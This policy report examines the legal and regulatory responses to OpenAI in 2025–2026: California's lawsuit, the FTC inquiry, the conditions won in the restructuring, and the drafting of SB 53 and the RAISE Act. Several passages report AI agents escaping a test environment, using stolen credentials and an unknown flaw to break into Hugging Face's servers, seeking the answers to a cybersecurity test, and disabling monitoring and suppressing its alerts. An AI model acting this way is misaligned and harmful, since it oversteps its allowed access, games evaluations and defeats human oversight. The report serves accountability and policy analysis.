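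No authority appears to have publicly accepted or rejected the allegations. If each release counted as one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million, not much more than the $2.22 million it spent on federal lobbying in six months. A formal finding that the company had broken a safety law would probably hurt it more than the fine.

### The attack on Hugging Face

By September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already investigating OpenAI over a separate matter, the July hack of Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged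 cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing the state's complaint, reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It disclosed the incident on July 21. In a longer report published on August 26, it promised more isolated testing, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring.

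Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item summarising a Politico article, quotes him saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". On September 30 he served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law.

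Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco on November 16. He accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had admitted more than 80 losses of control to his office but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his charge that the company withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

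OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Nobody has yet tested either side's account at trial.

### Why the lawsuit relies on older laws

The state's complaint relies on California's public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which the four nonprofits had used four days earlier. Its caption does not cite SB 53, and its opening pages, where the California Attorney General sets out the case, do not mention SB 53, the Midas Project or any other advocacy group's work. The state might still invoke SB 53, because a violation of it could count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

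SB 53's definitions may explain the choice. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either from the attack on Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have disputed each of those conditions.

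The regulator might have been less free to ignore a complaint about a later discovery. Boone notes that in early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Bonta cites this in the lawsuit, but as evidence that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive.

The older laws also offer more remedies than SB 53, which provides for fines. Under the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law, Bonta can ask a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests models. He also wants OpenAI to repay improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Fines under the Unfair Competition Law look small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Eighty incidents and two defendants would come to $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a business misled, and ChatGPT has so many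 users that the total could be enormous.

### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). On October 14, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and planned to make senior executives testify.

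The 2023 demand to OpenAI was less than half as long and concentrated on privacy and false statements. By 2026 the FTC was still using its ordinary consumer protection powers, but it was asking about unreleased models, a subject much closer to what AI safety groups worry about.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Curi's source said that demands to outside AI organisations would follow. A large company can hand 50 pages of questions to its lawyers, but a small nonprofit might have to stop other work to answer them. Regulators may also want documents from the groups that urge them to investigate AI testing.

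### Did anyone's complaint cause this?

The attack is the most obvious cause of California's lawsuit. Bonta named it when he announced his investigation, and most of the complaint's introduction describes it and similar incidents. Without the attack, he would have had no cybersecurity case of this kind to bring. Pennsylvania's attorney general also responded to the breach, announcing in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the state had joined a coalition of 15 states pressing the company for answers.

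Still, the attack alone does not explain why California sued only OpenAI, because other companies' agents also broke into outside systems, as the nonprofits' complaint describes. The attack may not have prompted the FTC's inquiry either. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the agency launched it "this summer", while Capelouto and Gold say only that it began earlier in the year. If the inquiry began before July, something else prompted it.

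The regulators' own interests help explain who acted and how. Bonta's office had spent a year and a half examining OpenAI's restructuring and had won safety commitments from it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). His lawyers knew the company well, and an incident like this made their agreement look weak. Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that he had also announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. A prominent case against an unpopular industry can also help an elected official's career, whatever the merits of the case.

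The White House had recently set up a Super Intelligence Force, with FTC chair Andrew Ferguson as one of its leaders. Curi presents the demands as one of several ways the Trump administration was being firm with AI companies. The FTC had enough political support to act without a nonprofit's complaint.

The evidence that the complainants influenced California is mostly indirect. The Midas Project's allegations appeared 16 days before the state's subpoena. They concerned risk assessments that OpenAI had not published, including one for loss of control, the danger that the attack on Hugging Face had made real. Bonta's complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, an accusation similar to the Midas Project's. Groups such as Public Citizen had pressed his office over a longer period to take an interest in OpenAI, which may have made it readier to act after the attack.

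The Midas Project's analysis can't have prompted Bonta's investigation, which was public at least a week earlier. The nonprofits sued four days before Bonta did, which might have affected the day he filed. But it is very unlikely to have affected his decision to sue, because his lawyers had already spent weeks on subpoenas and correspondence with OpenAI. The two lawsuits also have different aims. Bonta wants one company to test its models safely, while the nonprofits want five companies to stop developing new ones.

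The specifics of the case don't show that the complainants influenced it either. The policies that Bonta says OpenAI broke concern monitoring and secure test environments rather than missing risk tiers. His strongest figure, the 80 incidents, came from OpenAI's answers to his office. No official has publicly credited a group with prompting the case.

The attack therefore probably gave California its reason to sue, and Bonta's existing involvement with OpenAI made his office likely to bring the case. Outside groups may have made a small difference, though no public evidence shows it. If California added a claim under SB 53 over the missing risk tiers, that would be better evidence of influence, because the Midas Project would have made a distinctive argument months before the state adopted it, and nobody else would have an equally obvious claim to the credit.

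## Conditions won in the OpenAI restructuring

Bonta had a stronger position in 2025 because OpenAI was planning to change its legal structure, and he and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, could both go to court to stop it. OpenAI had to deal with them, though they could still ignore letters from nonprofits. By the end of October, OpenAI had abandoned its original plan and accepted about 20 conditions.

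### The structure OpenAI wanted to change

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab funded by donations. By 2019 it estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, far more than donors were likely to give. It therefore set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, as OpenAI (2024) explained when it announced its plan to restructure.

Investors in the new company could earn profits only up to a cap. An investor capped at 100 times their investment, for example, could turn $10 million into $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that its mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, took precedence over making a profit. In 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the nonprofit would govern AGI. Microsoft, a major investor, had a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI.

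Under OpenAI's plan of December 27, 2024, the for-profit would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and would run the business. The nonprofit would receive some shares and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it had to raise more money than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares.

The nonprofit would have gone from controlling the company to owning part of it. It might have had billions of dollars to spend on medical research, but no power to stop the company from releasing a dangerous model.

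### Why two attorneys general could object

Jennings and Bonta each had authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because they enforce charities' purposes in their states. Jennings represented the nonprofit's beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta supervised the nonprofit's assets in California, even though it is incorporated in Delaware. LAist noted that OpenAI had pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its mission. Either official could argue that the nonprofit was giving up control of the business for too little in return, or that it had no right to give up control at all.

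Nobody had tested how far these powers went in a case like this. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to Bonta, noted disagreements over the scope of his authority and over which state's law applied. The lawyers chose not to argue either point while cooperating with both offices.

OpenAI had a good reason to avoid a fight. In the same letter, the company told Bonta that many potential investors had turned it down because of its existing structure, and that those who did invest had made their funding conditional on changing that structure soon. Even a lawsuit that the state eventually lost could have delayed that money. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the article that first reported the letter, concluded that OpenAI feared anything that would slow its fundraising. The investors' deadlines therefore gave leverage to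 anyone who could prolong the review.

### What the groups did

Public Citizen was among the first to complain. It began arguing its case after OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and then took him back, according to The Markup (2025). Meta, a competitor, also applied pressure. In December 2024 it wrote to Bonta, urging him to stop the conversion and warning that otherwise startups could enjoy a charity's tax status until they began making money.

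On April 9, 2025, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition petitioned Bonta to act. According to OpenAI's reply, the coalition argued that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and was violating the terms of its tax exemption. It also argued that Microsoft controlled the company and that employees had backed Altman in 2023 to protect the value of their shares. It asked for sweeping remedies.

The same month, a second, much smaller coalition called Not For Private Gain sent both attorneys general an open letter comparing OpenAI's existing structure with the planned one. The coalition's organisers included Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018; Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology; and Nathan Calvin of Encode.

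The coalitions had different aims. EyesOnOpenAI wanted a fully independent charity to hold the nonprofit's assets, which the coalition valued at $180 billion or more. Not For Private Gain concentrated on keeping the nonprofit in charge of the business so that it could still affect how OpenAI built AI. An attorney general could have satisfied EyesOnOpenAI with a large enough payment to a separate foundation, but this would have given Not For Private Gain almost nothing it wanted.

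OpenAI also talked to civic groups directly. In April it appointed a commission to advise on its charitable work. The members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, the former head of a large California health foundation. Fortune (2025) noted that the appointments came just as scrutiny of the restructuring was increasing, and suggested that philanthropy might be only part of the reason.

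### OpenAI's reversal

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all. The for-profit would still become a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder. OpenAI said its board had decided this after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. The new structure would also remove the profit caps, which Altman told employees had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many competitors.

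On May 12, Not For Private Gain sent the attorneys general a second letter, this one about the revised plan. Three days later, OpenAI's lawyers answered the EyesOnOpenAI petition. They said its arguments echoed those of competitors who would profit from OpenAI's downfall, and singled out Musk. They also quoted the brief that twelve former employees had tried to file in his lawsuit. The employees had called the nonprofit's control a "fundamental safeguard" to argue against giving it up, but OpenAI's lawyers used the phrase as evidence that its 2019 structure had protected the mission well.

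The letter also shows that, even after the reversal, the company's directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, and that OpenAI did not propose an exception for safety. The nonprofit would appoint the directors, could remove them at will, and could block a sale or a change of mission. But the directors it chose would still be legally bound to weigh profits when deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

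In July, Aguilar and Bracy (2025), who both run California nonprofits, argued in *Why California’s attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI* that the reversal should not end Bonta's investigation.

### The conditions of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, a day after signing an agreement with Bonta, published as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for OpenAI's commitments, and Jennings issued a similar statement for Delaware. Advocates usually speak of 20 conditions, but the California agreement lists 21. The advocates appear to leave out the one that lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

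The most important conditions concern safety. When making decisions about safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.

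Other conditions let officials and the public check on OpenAI:

- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a move out of California.

The table below draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (November 2025), which compared the old structure, the December plan and the result. The last column is a judgement about how much of the old protection survived.

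| Issue | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result | For advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | On all decisions | No; directors balance the two | On safety and security decisions only | Half won |
| Power to halt a release | Yes, through control of the business | None | Yes, through the nonprofit's safety committee | Won |
| Control of the company's board | Nonprofit ran the business | Only a shareholder's votes | Nonprofit alone appoints directors; shareholders can also remove some | Half won |
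| Promise to stop competing with and help a safer project close to AGI | In OpenAI's Charter | Not mentioned | Company adopts the Charter, but not in its founding certificate | Half won |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares | Half won |
| Profit caps | Yes | Not mentioned | Removed | Lost |
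| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right | Lost |

Not For Private Gain wrongly states that OpenAI had not committed to making the mission the new company's public benefit. OpenAI made that commitment in its December 2024 announcement. The attorneys general added something by making the promise binding, but they did not have to get OpenAI to make it.

The dollar figures also overstate how much the nonprofit's stake rose, because much of the increase came from OpenAI's growth. The $30 billion figure comes from a January 2025 press report. At the time, estimates of OpenAI's value ranged from $157 billion to $340 billion, so $30 billion was about 9% to 19% of the company. By October OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, and the same share would have been worth roughly $45 billion to $95 billion, though the nonprofit got a larger share than that.

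The nonprofit also gave up its claim on all profits above the caps. Outsiders cannot judge whether the exchange was fair, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps or of the nonprofit's right to more shares. That right takes effect if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this gives the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer speed, even though its committee is supposed to decide when OpenAI should slow down.

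### Did the advocates cause the reversal?

The timing test provides only weak evidence that the April petition had an effect. The petition came 26 days before OpenAI changed its plan, but both reviews were already well under way. Jennings had opened hers on October 9, 2024, six months before the petition. The California Attorney General said he had spent a year and a half investigating, which, taken literally, would mean he began in spring 2024, before OpenAI's plan was public.

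EyesOnOpenAI has called itself one of the "driving forces" behind California's investigation and linked the investigation to OpenAI's reversal, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project. The petition cannot have started the investigation, which was already a year old by then. Individual coalition members may have contacted Bonta's office sooner, but Public Citizen has a better claim to have been early because it had been complaining since the crisis over Altman.

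OpenAI also had its own reasons to keep the nonprofit in control. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover bid by Musk. Giving the nonprofit sole power to appoint directors would also make a hostile takeover harder. The report came two months before the petition, and Not For Private Gain itself cites it as a possible explanation.

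Musk's lawsuit was another source of pressure, especially after March, when the judge offered him an early trial. Keeping the nonprofit in control gave OpenAI a better answer to his claim that it had abandoned its purpose.

Microsoft's bargaining explains other parts of the outcome. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement and by September had only a non-binding one, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) by Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board. Microsoft wanted shares and access to technology, and its new licence no longer excludes AGI, so its bargaining plausibly explains what advocates lost on AGI governance. It is unlikely to explain what they won, because there is no public sign that Microsoft wanted the nonprofit to have more power over safety.

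Accounts from those who made the decisions mostly credit the attorneys general. According to Delaware's announcement, which does not mention advocates, OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. In May, OpenAI also credited unnamed "civic leaders", who could equally have been its critics or the advisers it had just appointed. Both accounts are self-serving, since elected officials like to take credit for a concession and a company would rather seem to have listened to its community than to have given in to a legal threat.

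The attorneys general were therefore probably the main cause of the reversal. OpenAI could have ignored the petition if they had not been involved. They would have had a legal duty to review one of the largest charitable restructurings in history even without the petition, and Musk and Meta were also urging them to act. The groups may have made it politically harder to approve the original plan quickly, but no public evidence shows that this changed the decision.

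### Did they shape the conditions?

The case that civil society groups had influence is stronger for the conditions than for the reversal. Many of the 20 conditions only formalized what OpenAI had already offered in its letter of May 15, such as the nonprofit's power to appoint directors and to veto a change of mission. That letter did not include the rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety. Taylor's statement of September 11 included a weaker version, under which the mission would always guide safety decisions. OpenAI and the two offices must have worked out the rule between May and October.

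Not For Private Gain sent its second letter at the start of that period and says the result addressed many of its concerns. The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced the result. Jennings, however, says that putting the safety mission first had been one of her aims since her review began. Her claim is entirely plausible, though she wrote it after the deal, which makes it weaker evidence than a memo from 2024 would be. The exact form of the rule is not evidence of the coalition's influence either, since the coalition regretted that the rule left out matters such as lobbying.

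Of all the conditions, the one on the Charter most closely matches a small group's distinctive argument. In its brief in Musk's case, Encode had already questioned whether the new company could keep the Charter's promise to help a safer project. Jennings's office filed a brief at the same stage, so her lawyers could easily have read Encode's. A lawyer from the office later told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". But OpenAI had published the Charter on its website, and any lawyer reviewing the company would have come across it.

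In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) said OpenAI had made "several changes" because of its talks with the attorneys general, but did not say which. An internal draft from either office that quoted or attached a group's letter would be much better evidence of that group's influence than anything now public. Until one appears, it is reasonable to think that small groups slightly improved some of the safety conditions, but not that they won the whole package.

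### A real improvement or a weak deal?

Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original proposal. It gave most weight to the safety rule, the committee's power to halt a release and the nonprofit's power over the company's board. It also valued how the agreements would commit the attorneys general to active supervision. They could already investigate OpenAI if they chose, but the agreements would add regular meetings and specific promises to enforce.

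Others thought the states had settled for too little. Public Citizen called the new structure "impermissible" on the day OpenAI completed it, because it put the nonprofit below the for-profit. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's mission came first in every decision, but now it comes first only in decisions that count as safety or security matters. OpenAI has not published the documents that define this category. When deciding whether the company should lobby against a safety law, for example, its directors may consider what the law would cost shareholders.

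The nonprofit's control of the company's board may also be weaker than it looks. When the deal closed, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the nonprofit's directors were mostly appointing and supervising themselves. Two-thirds of the shareholders can remove company directors too, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. And the company's board decides which of its members count as independent.

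Bonta had aims besides safety. OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California, and the agreement opens with several paragraphs on the jobs and tax revenue the company brings to the state. He would have had reason to avoid a long court battle with a large local employer even if he thought he could win.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the outcome with different baselines. Advocates preserved the nonprofit's veto over dangerous releases, which it would have lost under the December 2024 plan. But the public lost a great deal relative to the 2019 structure, and Not For Private Gain agrees, having since called the restructuring a major loss. The critics' stronger argument is that Bonta could have refused any change. A successful lawsuit would have preserved the old structure, but if he had lost, OpenAI might have gone back to something like its first plan, with no conditions.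 Since no court had ruled on his authority over the restructuring, accepting a veto on safety decisions was a defensible compromise, provided that someone used it.

### The second outside director

OpenAI had one year to appoint a second director who, like Kolter, would serve on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The two finance executives it added in July 2026 did not count because they joined both boards. On September 9, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

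Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is not a compliant choice for the board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked for a new director with expertise relevant to safety oversight, and Christiano closely fits that description. But OpenAI appointed him seven weeks after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, when it badly needed to show that it took safety seriously. The deadline and the attack are more obvious causes than the coalition's request.

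There is a small legal doubt about whether OpenAI complied, because the agreement refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director". If "current" means someone already on the board in October 2025, OpenAI should have moved an existing director off the company's board instead of appointing a new one. Under Delaware's summary, OpenAI only needs two directors who are not on the company's board, which it now has. Neither attorney general appears to have objected.

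### The safety committee's record

Kolter testified at the Musk v. Altman trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said its requests for more information had led to other delays, and that nobody at the company had resisted. This is the best evidence that the committee has real power to delay models. However, the quoted testimony does not date the two formal requests. The committee has had its authority since September 2024, so it may have made one or both before the restructuring.

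The committee's staffing is harder to defend. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone working full-time on overseeing the company, although it had hired several people to make grants. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. At the same trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A few part-time directors would struggle to notice a problem that the company's staff had missed or chosen not to report.

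The attack on Hugging Face in July tested the arrangement. OpenAI employees had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May, and in late June they linked suspicious activity to a test but decided not to stop it. The conditions cover safety decisions like these. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack, but it has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

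Some OpenAI staff evidently regard the committee as a place to appeal to. In autumn 2026, after OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment teams, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee and two other bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. If the committee relies on employees to report problems, that fear would weaken it more than any gap in its formal powers.

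### How well OpenAI has kept the other conditions

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed all 20 conditions. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and partly compliant on one, the duty to reduce risks to teenagers and others. It thought the company might be breaking three: the rule on safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit resources and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. It found another three too early or too unclear to judge. It could only presume compliance with the remaining eight, because nothing public showed otherwise.

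Those eight presumptions are a weakness of the deal itself. Outsiders cannot see what happens at the quarterly meetings, read the contract that gives the safety committee its veto, or check that directors attend their training. The annual report could have filled some of these gaps, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring.

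EyesOnOpenAI published a harsher assessment in October, the *OpenAI Report Card*. Its main complaint about the boards is sound, since only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors, Christiano and Kolter, sit outside the company's board. Its claim that OpenAI met this condition "at the last minute" is less fair, because Christiano joined seven weeks before the deadline.

Several of its claims about safety go further than the evidence:

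- It says OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring. OpenAI may have dropped the word from some descriptions of itself, but by its own account it adopted the wording "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" in 2019. The California agreement preserved the mission in the nonprofit's founding certificate.
- Its summary says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. Its own details spread the closures over about two years, and OpenAI closed at least two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024.
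- It says the agreement requires the nonprofit to staff its safety committee properly. No clause does so. The company must give the nonprofit whatever resources it reasonably needs, and in a dispute the nonprofit's board decides what that is.

The missing staffing clause is a more serious problem than the report card describes. The company probably breaks no promise by not supplying safety staff if the nonprofit's board never asks for them, and nine of that board's 11 members also sit on the company's board. A future agreement could avoid this by specifying a number of full-time staff who answer only to the committee.

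The report card also lists business deals between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders have personal stakes. The largest is a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, whose shareholders include Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo. EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate that contract, Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. The deals do not prove that anyone broke the agreement, which requires a conflict of interest policy but does not ban such contracts. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI followed its policy because OpenAI has not published the details.

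### Has anyone enforced the agreement?

Neither attorney general is publicly known to have sued OpenAI over the conditions. California Attorney General Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit relies on older, more general laws, and the opening of the complaint does not mention the 2025 agreement. He may have found those laws easier to use. To enforce the safety rule, he would have to show what directors were thinking when they made a decision, or that they never considered it properly. Under consumer law, he can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did.

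The agreement gives California's attorney general ways to act. A San Francisco court can hear disputes about it, and his promise not to object depended on OpenAI having left out no material facts. A group that found such an omission would have a much stronger argument than one that disliked the deal. This is why the evidence from Musk's trial mattered to EyesOnOpenAI.

OpenAI's plan to go public may force the next decision. It filed preliminary paperwork in June, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the nonprofit's power to appoint directors and the committee's veto will survive the sale. If OpenAI needs the nonprofit to give up any rights over the board, Bonta must get 21 days' notice and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The agreement does not require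 anyone to tell the public, so advocates may have to make their case before they know what OpenAI has proposed.

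## When small groups help to write the rules

Advocates who respond to a company's plans often see them late, but a group that helps draft a law can put its ideas into the text before companies and officials have taken positions on it. Its opponents then have to ask for changes, as commenters do when an agency publishes a draft rule.

A small group needs a willing legislator, because only legislators can introduce bills. In California, that legislator is called the bill's author, and an outside organisation that proposes or backs the bill is called its sponsor. Sponsors typically help with the wording, recruit supporters and testify at hearings. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly supply labour and information to legislators who already agree with them. A small group can do this, since one good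 lawyer can do much of the work on a bill. But a legislator who already agreed might have found someone else to draft the bill, and the author can accept amendments the sponsor dislikes.

### California's failed bill

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024, with Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as sponsors. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable steps to prevent critical harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, its developer could have owed 10% of the cost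 of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them and said the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. He also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Yet he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which made it harder for him to reject every later bill.

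### What the governor's experts contributed

Newsom asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, to report on how to regulate advanced models. Meanwhile, Wiener started over with SB 53, a modest bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The experts published their final report in June 2025, and three weeks later Wiener added safety and transparency duties to the bill. Encode AI (2025), by then sponsoring SB 53 with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, said the new provisions drew on the experts' recommendations.

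Some of those recommendations are easy to recognise in SB 53. The experts proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting other people report them voluntarily, and the act does both. They also suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct that breaks no existing law.

But Wiener did not follow all of the experts' advice. They cautioned against using company size to decide who is covered, because a small developer can build a dangerous model, but SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies above a revenue threshold.

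The experts' claim to have influenced SB 53 meets most of the criteria in the attribution test. Their report came before the amendments, some of its proposals were specific, and the committee repeatedly credited the report in its analysis. Because Newsom had commissioned the report, it probably also made the bill easier for him to sign.

The sponsors' influence is harder to isolate. They were involved early, but no public draft shows which provisions they wrote. Wiener had already carried a much stronger bill, so he would probably have tried again without Encode. The sponsors may have mattered more in getting the bill passed. The committee's list of supporters has 56 entries, including unions, parents' groups and the University of California, though Encode appears under three different names.

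### What the sponsors gave up

Only nine organisations formally opposed SB 53, and four of them were willing to drop their opposition if Wiener amended it further. Even so, the last major amendments, on September 5, mostly favoured industry. According to the committee's analysis, Wiener narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", which is unusually direct evidence of influence. The table compares the amended bill with the version described in the same committee's July analysis, including changes the committee made that month.

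| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
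| Loss of control that developers must report | If it causes death, injury or damage to property rights | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Casualties that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The lower casualty threshold made the bill stricter, but nearly every other change in the table weakened it. The new definition of loss of control mattered within a year, because nobody reported an injury from the attack on Hugging Face. The July wording might have given California's attorney general a claim under SB 53, although a court would have had to decide whether the attack damaged anyone's property rights.

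Industry did not get everything it asked for. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before the state could fine them. They also opposed special whistleblower rules for AI and any threshold based on a developer's size. Wiener kept the whistleblower rules and raised the size threshold instead of removing it.

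OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August. Encode's Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, said the proposal in the letter would have waived all the requirements for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. OpenAI said it had not opposed SB 53 and had only tried to align it with other standards. The final act lets companies follow federal rules instead of the state's for incident reports, but only if the federal rules are at least as strict.

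In a letter supporting the amended bill, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. This helped the compromise succeed because it made the bill hard to portray as unworkable, but it also meant that a developer keeping its existing promises would have little to change. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

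### New York's RAISE Act

By then New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores also let the leading AI companies comment on one draft about a year before SB 53 became law and on another before he introduced the bill. Some responded in detail. Others, particularly venture capital groups, offered no comments and later paid for campaigns against the bill.

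New York's RAISE Act lost one of its strongest provisions, a requirement for independent audits, before the legislature voted. The requirement was in the March 2025 version, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced*, but not in the text that passed in June, published in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

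In New York, a governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" with legislators before signing a bill. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that on December 9, 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's entire text with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. She signed the bill ten days later, after legislators had won back some of what she had removed. The final column below is based on the negotiated version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

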